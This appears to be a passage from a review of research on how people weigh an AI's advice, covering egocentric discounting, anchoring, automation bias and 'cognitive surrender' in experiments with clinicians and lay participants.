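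The experiment can't show whether a weight of 0.41 was too low. Savers with different appetites for risk can both be right to ignore the same recommendation, and neither recommendation detectably improved people's return for the risk they took. Judging the weight requires a task in which the value of each source is known. Choi and colleagues cite one such study, in which Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026) found that people combining their own forecast with an algorithm's barely changed the weights when one source became more informative than the other. People who do this will rely too little on a very good AI and too much on a poor one.

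### How confidence and distance change the weight

*Receiving other people's advice* (Yaniv, 2004) reports experiments in which more knowledgeable people discounted advice more. It is reasonable for people who know more to adjust their estimates less, but people may judge their knowledge by their confidence, which can be higher or lower than their knowledge warrants.

Kovach and colleagues tested this with an AI advisor. They showed 377 Americans 160 photographs of faces each. For each face, participants gave the probability that the person was over 21. They then saw an "AI Assistant" prediction that the person was more likely over or under 21, and could revise their answer. At the end, they rated their confidence in their first judgments and estimated how often the AI was right.

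People who were more confident in their own estimates gave the AI less weight. The average weight was 0.34. It was about 0.03 lower for each extra 10 points of confidence (out of 100) and about 0.03 higher for each extra 10 points of believed AI accuracy. Someone with a confidence of 90 would give the AI about 0.11 less weight than someone with a confidence of 50 who believed the AI was equally accurate.

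Most of these people had little reason to discount the AI's advice. Their first judgments were on the right side of 50% in 61.8% of cases, while the AI was right in 76.3% and was more accurate than the first judgments of all but a handful of participants. After seeing its advice, they were right in only 66.2% of cases. Thirty-two people never changed an answer in 160 rounds, though their first judgments were no more accurate than the other participants'.

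Kovach and colleagues told half of the participants that the AI was right about 76% of the time and did better than most humans. These participants updated their estimates in much the same way as those who weren't told this. If overconfidence were the only reason people keep their first estimates, the information should have helped. But the test is weaker than it looks, because the message hardly changed what people believed. Participants who received it put the AI's accuracy at 68% on average, and the others put it at 67%.

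The weight people give to advice depends on its distance from their own estimate as well as on their confidence. Yaniv found in 2004 that this weight fell as the distance grew. *Using advice from multiple sources to revise and improve judgments* describes the same habit with sets of opinions, in which people heavily discounted those furthest from their own. Distrusting an outlier is somewhat reasonable, but a large gap between two estimates shows only that at least one of them is badly wrong, and people tend to assume that the advice is wrong.

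People also often keep their first estimate when advice is very close to it, as Schultze and colleagues found, because the advice seems to confirm their answer. Lee and colleagues' results with AI advice fit both observations. A larger gap between people's ratings and the AI's made them more likely to try to adjust, but they stayed closer to their own rating than to the AI's. A larger gap can therefore make people more likely to adjust at all, while reducing the share of the gap they cover.

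People in the face experiment moved furthest when the AI contradicted them most, but they don't seem to have covered a larger share of the distance towards its answer. Those who had put the chance of "over 21" at 10% or less, and then heard that the person was more likely over 21, went from 2.5% to 31.8% on average. Those who started between 40% and 50% moved up by only about 8 points. The model that best fitted the combined data has people go 41% of the way to a threshold of 68% after hearing "over 21", and stay put if they are already past it. It predicts moves of about 27 points from 2.5% and 9 points from 45%, close to what people did. The AI had also given only a verdict, so there was no number that could look absurdly far from their own.

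Bayes' rule gives a very different pattern. The AI classified as "over 21" about 83% of the people who were over 21 and 30% of those who weren't, so that classification multiplies the odds by about 2.75. If the person's first judgment is well calibrated and the AI's evidence is independent of it, 2.5% should become 6.6%, and 45% should become 69%. By this standard, participants moved far too little from the middle of the scale and far too much from the end. The large moves may still have been wise, because people whose first judgments were right only 61.8% of the time were not justified in being nearly certain, and the AI's disagreement gave them a reason to be less so.

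### Clinicians and Bayes' rule

Professionals might be expected to hold on to their answers more tightly than lay people. Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, in *Under what influence* (2026), measured this in four studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's advice and then made a final diagnosis. Their measure of self-anchoring uses cases in which the clinician was wrong at first and the AI was right. If the clinician stayed wrong in *a* of *N* decisions and switched to the right answer in *b* of them, it is

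$$\text{self-anchoring} = \frac{a/(N-a)}{b/(N-b)}$$

With 100 decisions, 10 missed corrections and 5 accepted ones, the ratio is (10/90)/(5/95), or about 2.1. A ratio above 1 means clinicians kept a wrong answer more often than they accepted the AI's right one.

| Study | Clinicians | AI accuracy | Self-anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI scans | 12 | 80% | 6.94 |
| Endoscopy videos | 274 | 80% | 1.90 |
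| Heart traces (ECGs) | 21 | 70% | 0.96 |
| Spine X-rays | 7 | 78% | 0.20 |

The figure for all four studies together is 2.00, but most of the decisions came from the endoscopy study, so it is weak evidence about clinicians in general. The X-ray result comes from seven people who each read 12 images.

The radiologists reading knee scans had some reason to keep their own answers, even though the value of 6.94 looks like stubbornness. Their first answers were right 79% of the time, and the AI was right 80% of the time. If their errors were independent, the AI would be right in only about 51% of disagreements, so always switching to its answer would have gained them almost nothing. The clinicians reading heart traces were right 56% of the time at first, against 70% for the AI. On the same assumption, the AI would be right in about 65% of the cases where exactly one of the two was right, and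 these clinicians accepted its corrections about as often as they missed them. The measure also counts only cases in which the AI turned out to be right, which neither group could know when deciding.

Comparing clinicians with Bayes' rule avoids judging them by hindsight. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, did this in an experiment with 227 radiologists, who gave the probability that a chest X-ray showed various conditions. The AI, an image classifier published in 2019, supplied its own probabilities and was more accurate than 78% of them. Agarwal and colleagues estimated how the radiologists combined the two sources with a model in log odds:

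$$\text{log odds}_{\text{final}} = b \times (\text{evidence from the AI}) + d \times (\text{log odds}_{\text{own}})$$

Bayes' rule sets both *b* and *d* to 1. The estimates were 0.26 for the AI's evidence and 0.87 for the radiologists' own. Suppose a radiologist thinks a condition has a 30% chance of being present, and the AI's reading is six times as likely if the condition is present as if it is absent. Under Bayes' rule, her estimate rises to 72%. With the estimated weights, it rises to only 43%. When Kovach and colleagues fitted a similar model to the face judgments in their study, the weights were 0.51 on the AI and 0.78 on the person's first judgment, so the lay participants also gave more weight to their own judgment, though the difference was smaller. That model fitted the face data much worse than the one with thresholds.

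The radiologists' results also count somewhat against anchoring as the main explanation. The published weights come from 68 radiologists who read the same cases with and without the AI. For 33 of them, the two readings of a patient were at least two weeks apart, in varying order, so they had no fresh estimate of their own to start from when they saw the AI's prediction. The other 35 always read without the AI first. Because the weights pool both groups, they don't show how much a recent first answer adds.

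In the model that fitted best, the radiologists not only discount the AI's evidence but also mistakenly treat it as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray. This second mistake can move their estimates in the wrong direction. If a radiologist sees a suspicious shadow and the AI puts the chance of an uncommon condition at 40%, that figure taken alone is a reason to worry more, because the condition is uncommon. But if the AI usually gives a much higher figure for patients who have both the shadow and the condition, 40% is a reason to worry less. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that ignoring this overlap moved the radiologist's estimate in the wrong direction in 21.5% of readings.

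This helps explain why access to the AI did not make the radiologists more accurate on average, even though it moved their answers toward a more accurate source. Access helped when the AI was confident and hurt when it was unsure. Agarwal and colleagues show that people whose only mistake is giving the AI too little weight still do better with it than without it, because each adjustment is in the right direction but too small. That no longer holds when ignoring the overlap reverses the direction of the adjustment, and giving the AI more weight would then make the error larger.

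## Anchoring on the AI's answer

People who cling to their own estimates move too little toward advice, but an outside number can also pull people too far. In the best-known demonstration, published in 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune numbered from 0 to 100 that they had rigged to stop at 10 or 65 (Collins, 2025, *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*). Participants said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was above or below the number on the wheel, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% in the group that saw 10 and 45% in the group that saw 65.

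The estimates differed by 20 points and the anchors by 55, so the wheel had a weight of 20/55, or about 0.36. The right weight was 0, because a spin of a wheel contains no information about the United Nations. On this question, the wheel influenced people about as much as another person's estimate usually does.

The wheel is an extreme case, however. In *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, Schley and Weingarten combined 2,601 results and found a large average effect of 0.83 standard deviations, but the effect was smaller or absent when the anchor was a random number or when people had an incentive to be accurate. In many anchoring experiments, people could take the number as a hint. Collins's example is the question of whether Elvis Presley was older or younger than 75 when he died. Someone asked this may assume that the questioner chose 75 for a reason, and letting that raise their estimate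 is not obviously irrational.

### Three accounts of anchoring

Tversky and Kahneman attributed anchoring to insufficient adjustment, in which people move away from the anchor only until they reach a value they find plausible. If anything from 25% to 45% seems plausible, someone who starts at 65% will stop at 45%, and someone who starts at 10% will stop at 25%.

Strack and Mussweiler point out in *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect* that adjustment can explain anchoring only if the anchor is implausible. They cite a 1987 study in which prices between 65,900 and 83,900 dollars influenced people's valuations of a house listed at 74,900 dollars. All of those prices were believable, so people had no reason to start adjusting. Most answers from an AI are also believable, so they give people no reason to adjust either.

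Strack and Mussweiler proposed that the anchor changes which evidence comes to mind. To judge whether the Mississippi is longer than 3,000 miles, a person might picture it running the whole height of the United States. If the question mentions 200 miles instead, they might picture only its course through Louisiana. When they then estimate the river's length, they more easily recall facts that fit the anchor.

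They tested this with 32 students. Some judged whether the Brandenburg Gate in Berlin was taller or shorter than either 150 or 25 metres, and then estimated its height or width. Others answered similar questions about Cologne Cathedral. If the number alone had caused the effect, it should have influenced estimates of both height and width. The high and low anchors produced estimates 1.75 standard deviations apart when both questions were about the same dimension, but only 0.24 apart when they were about different ones. This account implies that a doctor who reads an AI's answer of "fracture" would more readily notice features that suggest a fracture. But the experiment was very small, and Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, consider the theory refuted by later experiments.

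The third account treats anchoring as a way to save effort. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) summarises a 2018 version by Lieder and colleagues, in which people keep adjusting until the extra accuracy no longer justifies the extra time. Stopping short of the best answer is therefore a reasonable compromise. Like the first account, this one predicts that people in a hurry will stay closer to the anchor.

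Röseler and colleagues tested that prediction in four preregistered studies with 898 people. In one, 368 people saw what they believed was another participant's answer to questions such as how fast a house cat can run. Half of them then had 7 seconds to give their own answer. They took 4.2 seconds on average, compared with 9.9 for the others, but the anchors influenced both groups about equally. Across all four studies, the correlation between time pressure and the strength of anchoring was 0.02 (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09).

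These results count against the idea that people steadily move away from an anchor as time passes. They are weaker evidence against the effort-based account, because the studies offered no reward for accuracy and even unhurried participants had little reason to keep thinking. Two of the studies used unusual answer formats that made the anchoring effect disappear, so the evidence comes mainly from the other two. Psychologists still don't agree on why anchoring happens.

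### Separating anchoring from reasonable use of advice

An AI's answer is usually informative, so moving toward it is not in itself a bias. For the sales manager, a weight of 0.5 on the AI's answer was too low in ordinary months and too high in the month of the cancelled order. Only weight above the best level counts as anchoring, although some researchers, such as Rosbach and colleagues in a study of pathologists, count any weight on the AI's advice as anchoring.

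Giving people advice they know is worthless can isolate the excess influence of advice, because any movement toward it is unwarranted. *On the inability to ignore useless advice* (Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt, 2017) reports four such experiments using the judge-advisor procedure. Participants adjusted their estimates toward advice that the researchers had introduced as useless, and this effect remained after the researchers controlled for how much participants had meant to use the advice. The strength of the effect did not depend on the quality of the advice.

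If anchoring pulls people equally toward good and bad advice, it adds the same amount to the weight they intend to give either one. Suppose it adds 0.1. Someone who intends to give an equally accurate advisor a weight of 0.3 ends up giving 0.4, which is closer to the ideal of 0.5. Someone who intends to ignore a random number still gives it a weight of 0.1, so a first estimate of 100 and a random number of 300 produce a final answer of 120. Anchoring can therefore offset some egocentric discounting when the advice is good, but it does harm when the advice is bad.

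A second approach is to describe the same number in two ways. In four experiments, Hütter and Fiedler (2019), in *Advice taking under uncertainty*, presented numbers either as advice or as arbitrary anchors. People gave the arbitrary numbers less weight, but those numbers still shifted their judgments. Participants' confidence was related to how far they moved toward advice, but not to how far they moved toward arbitrary numbers. This suggests that people followed the arbitrary numbers without considering them informative. Whether the advice was said to come from a human or a computer made no difference.

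Researchers can also keep the information the same and change only its order. A doctor who reads a scan before seeing the AI's opinion ends up with the same facts as one who sees the opinion first. If the two orders lead to different final diagnoses on average, the information in the AI's opinion can't be the reason. The cause could still be something other than anchoring, since doctors who see the opinion first might examine the scan less carefully.

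Learning can look like anchoring too. A man who consistently underestimates distances between European cities may notice after a few rounds that the AI's figures are always higher than his, and start to guess higher. His answers are then closer to the AI's because he has learned that the distances are longer than he thought. New questions can distinguish learning from anchoring. An anchor should affect his answer to the current question, while learning should also improve his first estimates on later questions, before he sees any advice.

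*Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System* (Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt, 2025) reports this kind of improvement in three experiments, particularly when the advice was accurate. In the first experiment, 189 students estimated 10 distances between European capitals without advice. They then estimated 20 more, with advice from earlier participants or, in a control group, without it. The control group showed how much people improve through practice alone. Without a similar check, researchers who compare people's answers with and without an AI at the end of a long session may mistake such learning for anchoring.

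### Two experiments with a misleading AI

Rastogi and colleagues tested for anchoring on an AI's answer before these distinctions were common in research on AI advice. They recruited 47 people online to predict whether students would pass or fail a class, using ten facts about each student, such as past failures, absences and weekly study hours. The AI was a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that turns these facts into a probability.

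Participants first practised on 15 students, and after each prediction they saw the AI's prediction and the right answer. The researchers told them the AI was 85% accurate and chose practice cases to match, but its real accuracy on new cases was 66.5%. Participants then made predictions for another 36 students with the AI's prediction in view. The researchers reversed the AI's correct predictions for eight of these students, so it was right in 58% of the 36 cases.

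The time limit was 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per student, and participants could not move on early. If people start from the AI's prediction and adjust away from it as time allows, they should reject more of the reversed predictions when they have longer. Participants rejected 48% of the reversed predictions with 10 seconds and 67% with 25 seconds. The fitted increase was about one percentage point per second (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 1.8). On the other 28 students, participants disagreed with the AI about 10% of the time, whatever the limit.

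This is weak evidence of anchoring. People can read ten facts more carefully in 25 seconds than in 10, so they would probably catch more of the AI's errors even if its prediction didn't anchor them. The experiment had no group working without the AI under the same time limits, which would have shown how much of the increase came from better reading. Collins adds that people might have deferred to the AI unless they saw a clear reason not to, which would look the same as adjusting from an anchor. He also points out that the only reported test was close to the threshold for statistical significance and that the researchers had not registered their analysis in advance.

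The second experiment did include a group without the AI. The experiment's 479 participants saw three useful facts about each student that the AI lacked. The researchers again described the AI as 85% accurate, although it was right about 60% of the time. Two groups had more time for students when the AI was less confident about them, and one of these groups also saw whether the AI's confidence was high or low.

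| Group | Seconds per student | Accuracy overall | Accuracy when the AI was wrong and had low confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 25 | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| AI, constant time | 17.5 | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| AI, random time | 10 or 25 | 61.1% | 36.2% |
| AI, more time when its confidence was low | 10 or 25 | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| The same, with the AI's confidence shown | 10 or 25 | 61.9% | 43.8% |

Seeing a wrong prediction cut people's accuracy from about 62% to 37% on the cases in the last column. Time pressure does not explain the drop, since the group with extra time and the group without the AI both had 25 seconds for each of those cases. Extra time alone did not help much, since accuracy was 37.5% with 25 seconds and 36.4% with 17.5. Accuracy improved noticeably only when people could also see that the AI was unsure. Overall accuracy hardly differed between the groups, because people with the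 AI gained about as much when it was right as they lost when it was wrong.

### Whether the participants were biased

Rastogi and colleagues attributed the losses to anchoring bias. Collins objects that participants had good reason to trust the AI. The researchers had told them it was 85% accurate, and the practice cases were consistent with that. To avoid losing any accuracy when the AI was wrong, participants would have had to ignore it completely, which would have made no sense given what they knew.

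According to the published figures, people working alone were right about 62% of the time. Someone who believed that the AI was right 85% of the time, and that its errors were independent of their own, should have expected it to be right in about 78% of disagreements. The AI was in fact right in just under half of the cases where its prediction differed from the answer of someone working alone. Participants who deferred to the AI were therefore acting sensibly on a false belief about how often it would be right when they disagreed with it.

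Rastogi and colleagues' own model of anchoring has the same difficulty. It multiplies three odds ratios, each of which shows how strongly one source favours a pass over a fail:

$$\text{final odds} = (\text{evidence})^{\alpha} \times (\text{AI's prediction})^{\beta} \times (\text{prior belief})^{\gamma}$$

Under Bayes' rule, all three exponents are 1. Anchoring on the AI means β is above 1, so the AI's prediction counts for more than it should. If an AI is right 85% of the time whether students pass or fail, its prediction of a pass should multiply the odds of passing by 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7. If it is right 60% of the time, its prediction should multiply them by 0.60/0.40, or 1.5.

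Suppose a participant multiplies the odds by 5.7. β is 1, meaning no bias, if we calculate it from the accuracy the researchers claimed, but about 4.3 if we use the AI's real accuracy, because 1.5 to the power of 4.3 is about 5.7. The experiments recorded how often people agreed with the AI, which increases both when β is higher and when people believe the AI is more accurate. We therefore can't work out β from how often participants agreed without knowing what they believed.

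The effect of showing the AI's confidence is ambiguous for the same reason. Seeing it might have reduced people's anchoring, but even a person with no anchoring bias would have used it to decide which predictions to trust less.

Collins goes further and argues that people more often stray too far from good advice than stay too close to it. He reanalysed data from a 2018 study by Dietvorst and colleagues, in which some participants could adjust a statistical model's forecasts. Among those who chose to use the model, people who could adjust each forecast by up to 10 points ended up about as accurate as the model alone. People who could change ten of the forecasts by any amount made them worse. Collins also cites a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 studies by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that people and AI together usually did worse than the better of the two alone. This is weaker support, because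 people who followed a poor AI too closely would produce the same result. The exam-question data from Kong and colleagues fit his claim better, because participants followed GPT-4o less often than its record and their own stated confidence justified.

Collins is right that the two student experiments do not establish anchoring. They show that a wrong prediction from a trusted AI lowers accuracy, but people with no bias could have made the same mistakes after hearing the same false claim. But his broader argument does not rule out anchoring. Beliefs about accuracy cannot explain why people move toward numbers they know are useless, as they did in the 2017 experiments. People can also be pulled toward a number and still move too little overall. None of these experiments measures how strongly people are pulled toward advice from an AI they have good reason to trust.

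### Two anchors

A person who makes an estimate and then sees an AI's answer can anchor on either one. Suppose the woman who guessed 100 kilometres sees 140 from an AI whose typical error is half hers. If their errors are independent, her best final answer is 132. If she anchors on her own estimate, she will answer too low, perhaps 115. If she anchors on the AI's answer, she will answer too high, perhaps 138. If both anchors affect her equally, she might answer 132 without having weighed the evidence well.

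Which anchor causes the larger error depends on how good the AI is. When the best answer is 132, moving all the way to the AI's number leaves her only 8 kilometres from it, while staying at her own leaves her 32 away. If the AI is so poor that the best weight is 0.2, the best answer is 108 and the two errors are reversed.

Tversky and Kahneman showed that a number people produce themselves can act as an anchor. They gave students five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers from 1 to 8, which is 40,320. The median estimate was 512 when the numbers were listed from 1 to 8 and 2,250 when they were listed from 8 to 1, apparently because students worked out the first few steps and extrapolated from the result.

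The evidence that people anchor on their own first estimates when they receive advice is less clear. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* lists this anchoring as one of several causes of egocentric discounting that can operate together. But Treffenstädt (2017), in *The Consequences of Disregarding Advice in Judge-Advisor Systems*, notes that studies able to compare the explanations have found more support for overconfidence and for people's lack of access to the advisor's reasons.

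Useless advice helps tell the two anchors apart. Someone anchored only on their own estimate should keep it, while someone anchored on the advice should move toward the advice. In the 2017 experiments, people moved toward the advice even though the judge-advisor procedure had them form their own estimate first. Forming an estimate first therefore does not remove the advice's influence.

A person's own anchor may also shift if they don't write it down. Rebholz and colleagues group anchoring and advice taking with hindsight bias, in which people who have learned an answer remember their earlier estimate as closer to it than it was. If the woman hadn't written down her guess, she might remember it as 110 after seeing 140, and then adjust from 110.

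Changing the order does not easily separate anchoring on one's own estimate from anchoring on the AI's answer. People who see the AI's answer first have no estimate of their own to anchor on, so both kinds of anchoring predict final answers closer to the AI's than if people had estimated first. Neither kind easily explains why people in Rader and colleagues' experiments adjusted away from human advice that they saw first.

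## Automation bias, or accepting an AI's answer without checking it

Anchoring distorts a person's judgment as they form it, whereas a person with automation bias may never form one. Psychologists first studied automation bias in aviation, where computers had taken over much of the instrument monitoring.

### Errors of omission and commission

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known experiment on automation bias in 1999. Eighty students tracked a target in a simple flight simulation while watching several gauges. Half also had a computer aid that alerted them when a gauge needed a response and recommended which response to make. The gauges were always accurate. The aid was usually right but sometimes missed an event or recommended the wrong response.

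An error of omission is missing a problem because the machine didn't flag it. When the aid missed an event, students who had the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without one. An error of commission is following a machine's wrong recommendation when other evidence contradicts it. Students followed about 65% of the aid's wrong recommendations, even though their gauges showed the right response.

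Professionals made the same errors. In a 1998 study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 25 airline pilots flew a more realistic simulator that at one point falsely warned of an engine fire. The pilots who saw the warning shut the engine down, although the other instruments showed it running normally. Many later remembered other signs of fire that the simulator had never displayed.

### Complacency and attention

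Complacency means checking an automated system less often than its reliability warrants. In a 1993 experiment, Raja Parasuraman and colleagues asked people to steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automated system monitored the engines. People noticed about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when its reliability kept changing. People whose only task was to monitor the engines noticed nearly all the failures in either case, so the failures were not hard to see.

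Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey drew on such results in a 2010 review that explained complacency and automation bias by how people divide their attention. People with several tasks shift attention away from whatever the machine seems to be handling. Usually nothing goes wrong, so checking seems unnecessary and they check even less. This leads to omission errors, because nobody is looking at the evidence when the machine misses something. Commission errors can occur even when people do look. In some experiments, participants opened all the information they needed to disprove a wrong diagnosis but followed the diagnosis anyway, apparently without taking the information in.

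However, a missed error does not prove complacency. Neville Moray pointed out that even someone who divides their attention as well as possible will miss some failures. Suppose that checking an AI's answer takes 2 minutes and always reveals a mistake, while a missed mistake takes 30 minutes to repair. Checking saves time overall only if the AI is wrong more than once in 15 answers. If it is wrong once in 50, a person who never checks will make errors of omission and commission but still save time overall.

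### Telling automation bias from anchoring

Suppose three pathologists each estimate what percentage of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells. The right answer is 20%, but an AI's estimate is 40%. The laboratory will run a genetic test only on samples with at least 25% tumour cells.

- Maria doesn't look at the sample and enters 40%.
- David looks at it, but he starts from 40% and adjusts downward only until the figure seems plausible. He enters 32%.
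- Leila looks at it and would have said 20%. She knows that her typical error is twice the AI's and that their errors are independent, so she gives the AI a weight of 0.8 and enters 36%.

All three send an unsuitable sample for testing. A study that counted wrong answers after wrong advice would record three commission errors, but only Maria shows automation bias. David is anchoring, and Leila has made the best use of what she knew.

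They also need different help. Maria needs a reason to look at the sample, and David needs a way to look at it without starting from 40%. Leila would benefit only from knowing which samples the AI tends to get wrong. A researcher could identify Maria from a record of where each of them looked. To tell David from Leila, the researcher would also need to know what each would have answered alone and how accurate each is compared with the AI.

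### Wrong suggestions in radiology

In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI. The researchers had chosen the categories themselves, and after a series of correct suggestions, they made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Accuracy with right suggestions | Accuracy with wrong suggestions |
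|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestions were right and a large difference when they were wrong. But no radiologist read the mammograms without suggestions, so the 60-point drop among inexperienced radiologists combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the help from right ones.

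*Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes a study published in *Radiology* in July 2026 that compared readings with and without a commercial AI tool. Yan Chen and colleagues at the University of Nottingham had 10 readers interpret 60 cases alone and then, six weeks later, with the AI marking suspicious areas. The cases included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. The readers' median sensitivity for these cancers (the share they caught) fell from 71% alone to 39% with the AI.

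Eye tracking showed that readers also looked slightly less at these cases, fixing their gaze 0.44 times per second instead of 0.47, and for 0.54 seconds at a time instead of 0.56. That is about a tenth less time in total, which seems too little to explain why readers missed so many more cancers. Most of them probably still looked at the images but judged them differently when the AI had marked nothing. That may be reasonable in ordinary screening. If an AI rarely misses a cancer, the absence of a mark is evidence that the breast is healthy, and this test contained far more cancers missed by the AI than a reader would normally see.

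Readers showed no sign of commission errors. Of the healthy scans on which the AI marked something, they correctly cleared 39% with the AI, up from 21% without it. If they had simply accepted its marks, they would have cleared fewer. They may have cleared more because they became more reluctant to recall any patient in the second round, which would have lowered sensitivity and raised specificity (the share of healthy scans they cleared) whatever the AI had marked. The study's design doesn't rule this out, because every reader worked alone first and with the AI second.

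*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) did find commission errors in a study of nine radiologists looking for aneurysms, or bulges in the brain's arteries. Each read 20 scans with and without AI, at least four weeks apart. When using the AI, they looked at its marks before the original images. Ten of the scans contained false alarms. The three least experienced readers rated the falsely marked spots as certainly normal 63% of the time without the AI and 23% of the time with it. The figure for board-certified radiologists fell from 60% to 47%, a drop that could be due to chance, and for the three specialists in brain imaging it stayed at 63%.

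The inexperienced readers recommended follow-up MRI scans for 21 of the false alarms, compared with 9 when working alone. They did not necessarily believe that these were aneurysms, since many may only have moved from "certainly not" to "likely not". Some of the extra recommendations may have been self-protection, as two of the nine radiologists said the legal risk of ignoring an AI's finding would make them feel compelled to follow it up even when they doubted it. The inexperienced readers also found all the real aneurysms with the AI, compared with 69% without it.

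Experiments with many planted errors measure the effect of wrong advice, so they can't show whether an AI does more harm than good. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of studies of clinicians using AI, finds that the evidence of harm comes from single studies or weak designs, while randomised trials show benefits in detection tasks. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, for example, AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading by two radiologists.

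### Measuring the rate with a baseline

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) gave 28 pathology professionals the task from the tumour-cell example. The participants, most with over 15 years of experience, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later they judged the same images again with an AI's estimates on the screen. The AI was a working cell-detection model that was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

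The estimate a person makes before seeing the AI's, or baseline, lets researchers exclude mistakes already made without the AI. Rosbach and colleagues counted automation bias only when a person's baseline was on the correct side of the 25% threshold, the AI's estimate was on the wrong side, and the person then switched to the wrong side.

In 38 of the 560 judgments that people made with the AI (about 7%), people who had been right alone moved to the wrong side of the 25% line. In another 29, people who had been wrong alone moved to the correct side when the AI was right. Harmful changes outnumbered helpful ones, but the AI still reduced the average error from about 14 percentage points to 12. Both can be true because most improvements in an estimate do not move it across the 25% line.

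The 7% rate is easy to misread because the 560 judgments include cases where automation bias, as the researchers defined it, could not occur because the AI was right or the pathologist had already been wrong. If it could have occurred in 200 of the judgments, pathologists gave up a right answer 19% of the time when the AI was wrong, and if it could have occurred in only 100, the rate was 38%.

Some of the 38 changes might also have happened without the AI. Someone who estimates 23% one day may well estimate 27% two weeks later. The experiment had no group that judged the images twice without the AI, so it couldn't measure how often this happens.

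The same gap affects the study's main measure of the AI's influence, a modified weight on advice that averaged 0.51:

$$\frac{|\text{final} - \text{first}|}{|\text{final} - \text{advice}| + |\text{final} - \text{first}|}$$

This measure equals the ordinary weight on advice when the final estimate lies between the first estimate and the advice. Unlike the ordinary weight, it can never be negative, so a pathologist who first said 20%, saw the AI's estimate of 40% and then said 10% would score 0.25, even though she moved away from the AI's estimate.

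If a pathologist ignores the AI, her first estimate, her second estimate and the AI's estimate are three separate readings of the same image. If all three are equally accurate and their errors are independent, her second estimate will on average be as close to the AI's as to her first, and her score will average 0.5. Real pathologists probably repeat some of their own errors, so those who ignored the AI would average less than 0.5. The experiment did not measure how consistent they were, so we can't tell how much of the 0.51 reflects the AI's influence. The same study's regression, which gave weights of 0.55 to the first estimate and 0.44 to the AI's, has the same weakness.

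Rosbach and colleagues also tested time pressure by giving people only 10 seconds for half of the images. The rate of automation bias was 19 cases in 280 both with and without the limit. The errors in those cases averaged 28 percentage points under time pressure and 19 without it, but there were too few cases to be sure of the difference.

Time pressure also raised the modified weight from 0.48 to 0.54. Rosbach and colleagues interpret this as stronger anchoring, but unbiased people would also have relied more on the AI, because their own estimates became less accurate. Without the AI, the time limit increased the pathologists' average error from 13.6 to 15.3 points. If the AI was as accurate as an unhurried pathologist and its errors were independent of the pathologists' errors, the best weight on its estimate would have risen from 0.50 to 0.56, about as much as the measured weight did.

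### Following a chatbot's wrong answers

A mark on a scan is easy to check against the image, whereas a chatbot also gives reasons for its answer. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They consider it broader than automation bias because the person stops reasoning about the question altogether.

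Three experiments used puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which a tempting wrong answer comes to mind first. Some participants could consult GPT-4o in a chat window beside each puzzle. Hidden instructions made the AI give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. In the first experiment, the 121 people without the AI got 45.8% of the puzzles right. The 238 who could consult it got 71.0% right when its answer was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. Their confidence averaged 77 out of 100, compared with 65 for those without the AI.

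Participants opened the chat for just over half of the puzzles. When they did and the AI was wrong, they gave its answer 80% of the time. The AI may have misled them less often than that, because many people would have given the same wrong answers anyway. Participants didn't record an answer before opening the chat, so there is no way to tell how often the AI changed their answer.

Random assignment allows a better estimate. A wrong AI lowered accuracy by 14.3 points across all puzzles, but people opened the chat for only 52.8% of them. If the AI affected accuracy only when people opened the chat, a wrong AI lowered accuracy on those puzzles by about 27 points (14.3/0.528). By the same calculation, a right answer from the AI raised it by about 46 points.

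The figures do not measure how carefully people read the AI's answers. Someone who studied the explanation and found it convincing would look the same in the data as someone who copied the answer at once. Participants who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, and those who scored higher on a short reasoning test were less likely to. Both results are consistent with people being persuaded by the explanation or copying the answer without checking it.

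In the second experiment, a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle did not make people follow the AI's wrong answers more often (72% with the limit and 75% without it). In the third, half of the participants earned money for right answers and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right.

| | No payment or feedback | Payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was right | 87.6% | 92.2% |
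| Rejected the AI when it was wrong | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Accuracy without the AI | 42.4% | 64.2% |

With payment and feedback, people accepted more of the AI's right answers and rejected more of its wrong ones. But payment and feedback didn't reduce how much worse people did when the AI was wrong than when they worked alone. The gap was 12 points without payment and feedback and 19 points with them, a difference that could be due to chance. People who tried harder rejected more of the AI's mistakes, but they would also have solved more of the puzzles on their own.

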